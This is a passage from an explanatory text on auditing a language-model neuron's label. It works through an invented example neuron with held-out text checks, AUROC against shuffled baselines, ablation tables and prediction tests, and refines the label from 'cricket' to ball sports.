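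A low score can mean that the label is wrong or that no short label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues against grading labels by their similarity to a "correct" description, because many neurons probably have none. If several labels all predict the neuron's activations poorly, the accurate entry for the display is "no adequate description found".

### An audit of one neuron

Neuron 4310 from the earlier sample entry shows how the checks fit together. Its panel lists two concepts, database queries and cricket reports, both found in English web text. The neuron and all the results below are invented.

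The analyst starts with three new collections of text. In computer code, the top 50 examples are all database queries, with activations from 4 to 6. In newspapers, 37 of the top 50 are about cricket and 13 are about baseball, with activations from 2 to 3. In novels, no activation exceeds 1. Both themes appear again, but the second label was too narrow, so the analyst changes it to "cricket and baseball".

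To compare the neuron with chance, the analyst collects 500 new texts on databases, 500 on the two sports and 500 on other subjects. The AUROC against the other subjects is 0.97 for databases and 0.91 for the sports. A neuron with both concepts has to score high on both, so the analyst uses the lower figure, 0.91. In 1,000 shuffles, the best such score for any neuron in the layer is 0.58, which gives p = 1/1,001. The best of 100 random directions scores 0.74. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the neuron separates the concepts from other subjects better than the random directions do.

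Next, the analyst fixes activations at their average and measures how much the model's prediction error rises:

| Neurons fixed | Databases | Cricket and baseball | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 4310 | 0.80% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Three closely correlated neurons | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| All four | 0.85% | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| Random sets of four | Below 0.06% | Below 0.06% | Below 0.06% |

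Neuron 4310 clearly matters for databases. It also responds to sports reports, but fixing it alone seems to have no effect on them. The other three neurons probably compensate, since fixing all four does three times as much damage on sports reports as fixing only those three.

Finally, the analyst writes predictions for 100 new texts of each kind and counts a text as active if its highest activation exceeds 1:

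| New texts | Prediction | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of databases, without tables or code | Active | 94 |
| Cricket and baseball reports, without scores | Active | 83 |
| Both subjects in one text | Active | 97 |
| Tables of train times | Inactive | 5 |
| Articles about bats, the animals | Inactive | 3 |
| Tennis reports | Inactive | 64 |

The results for train timetables rule out tables as the common cause, and those for articles about bats rule out a single shared word. The tennis result contradicts the label. "Sports in which players hit a ball" would fit all the results, but the analyst chose that wording after seeing them, so it needs a test on fresh texts. In that test, 78 of 100 reports on golf and hockey activate the neuron, compared with 6 of 100 on swimming and cycling. The panel can now list two concepts, databases and sports in which players hit a ball, with a note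 that the neuron's effect on sports text appears only when similar neurons are also fixed.
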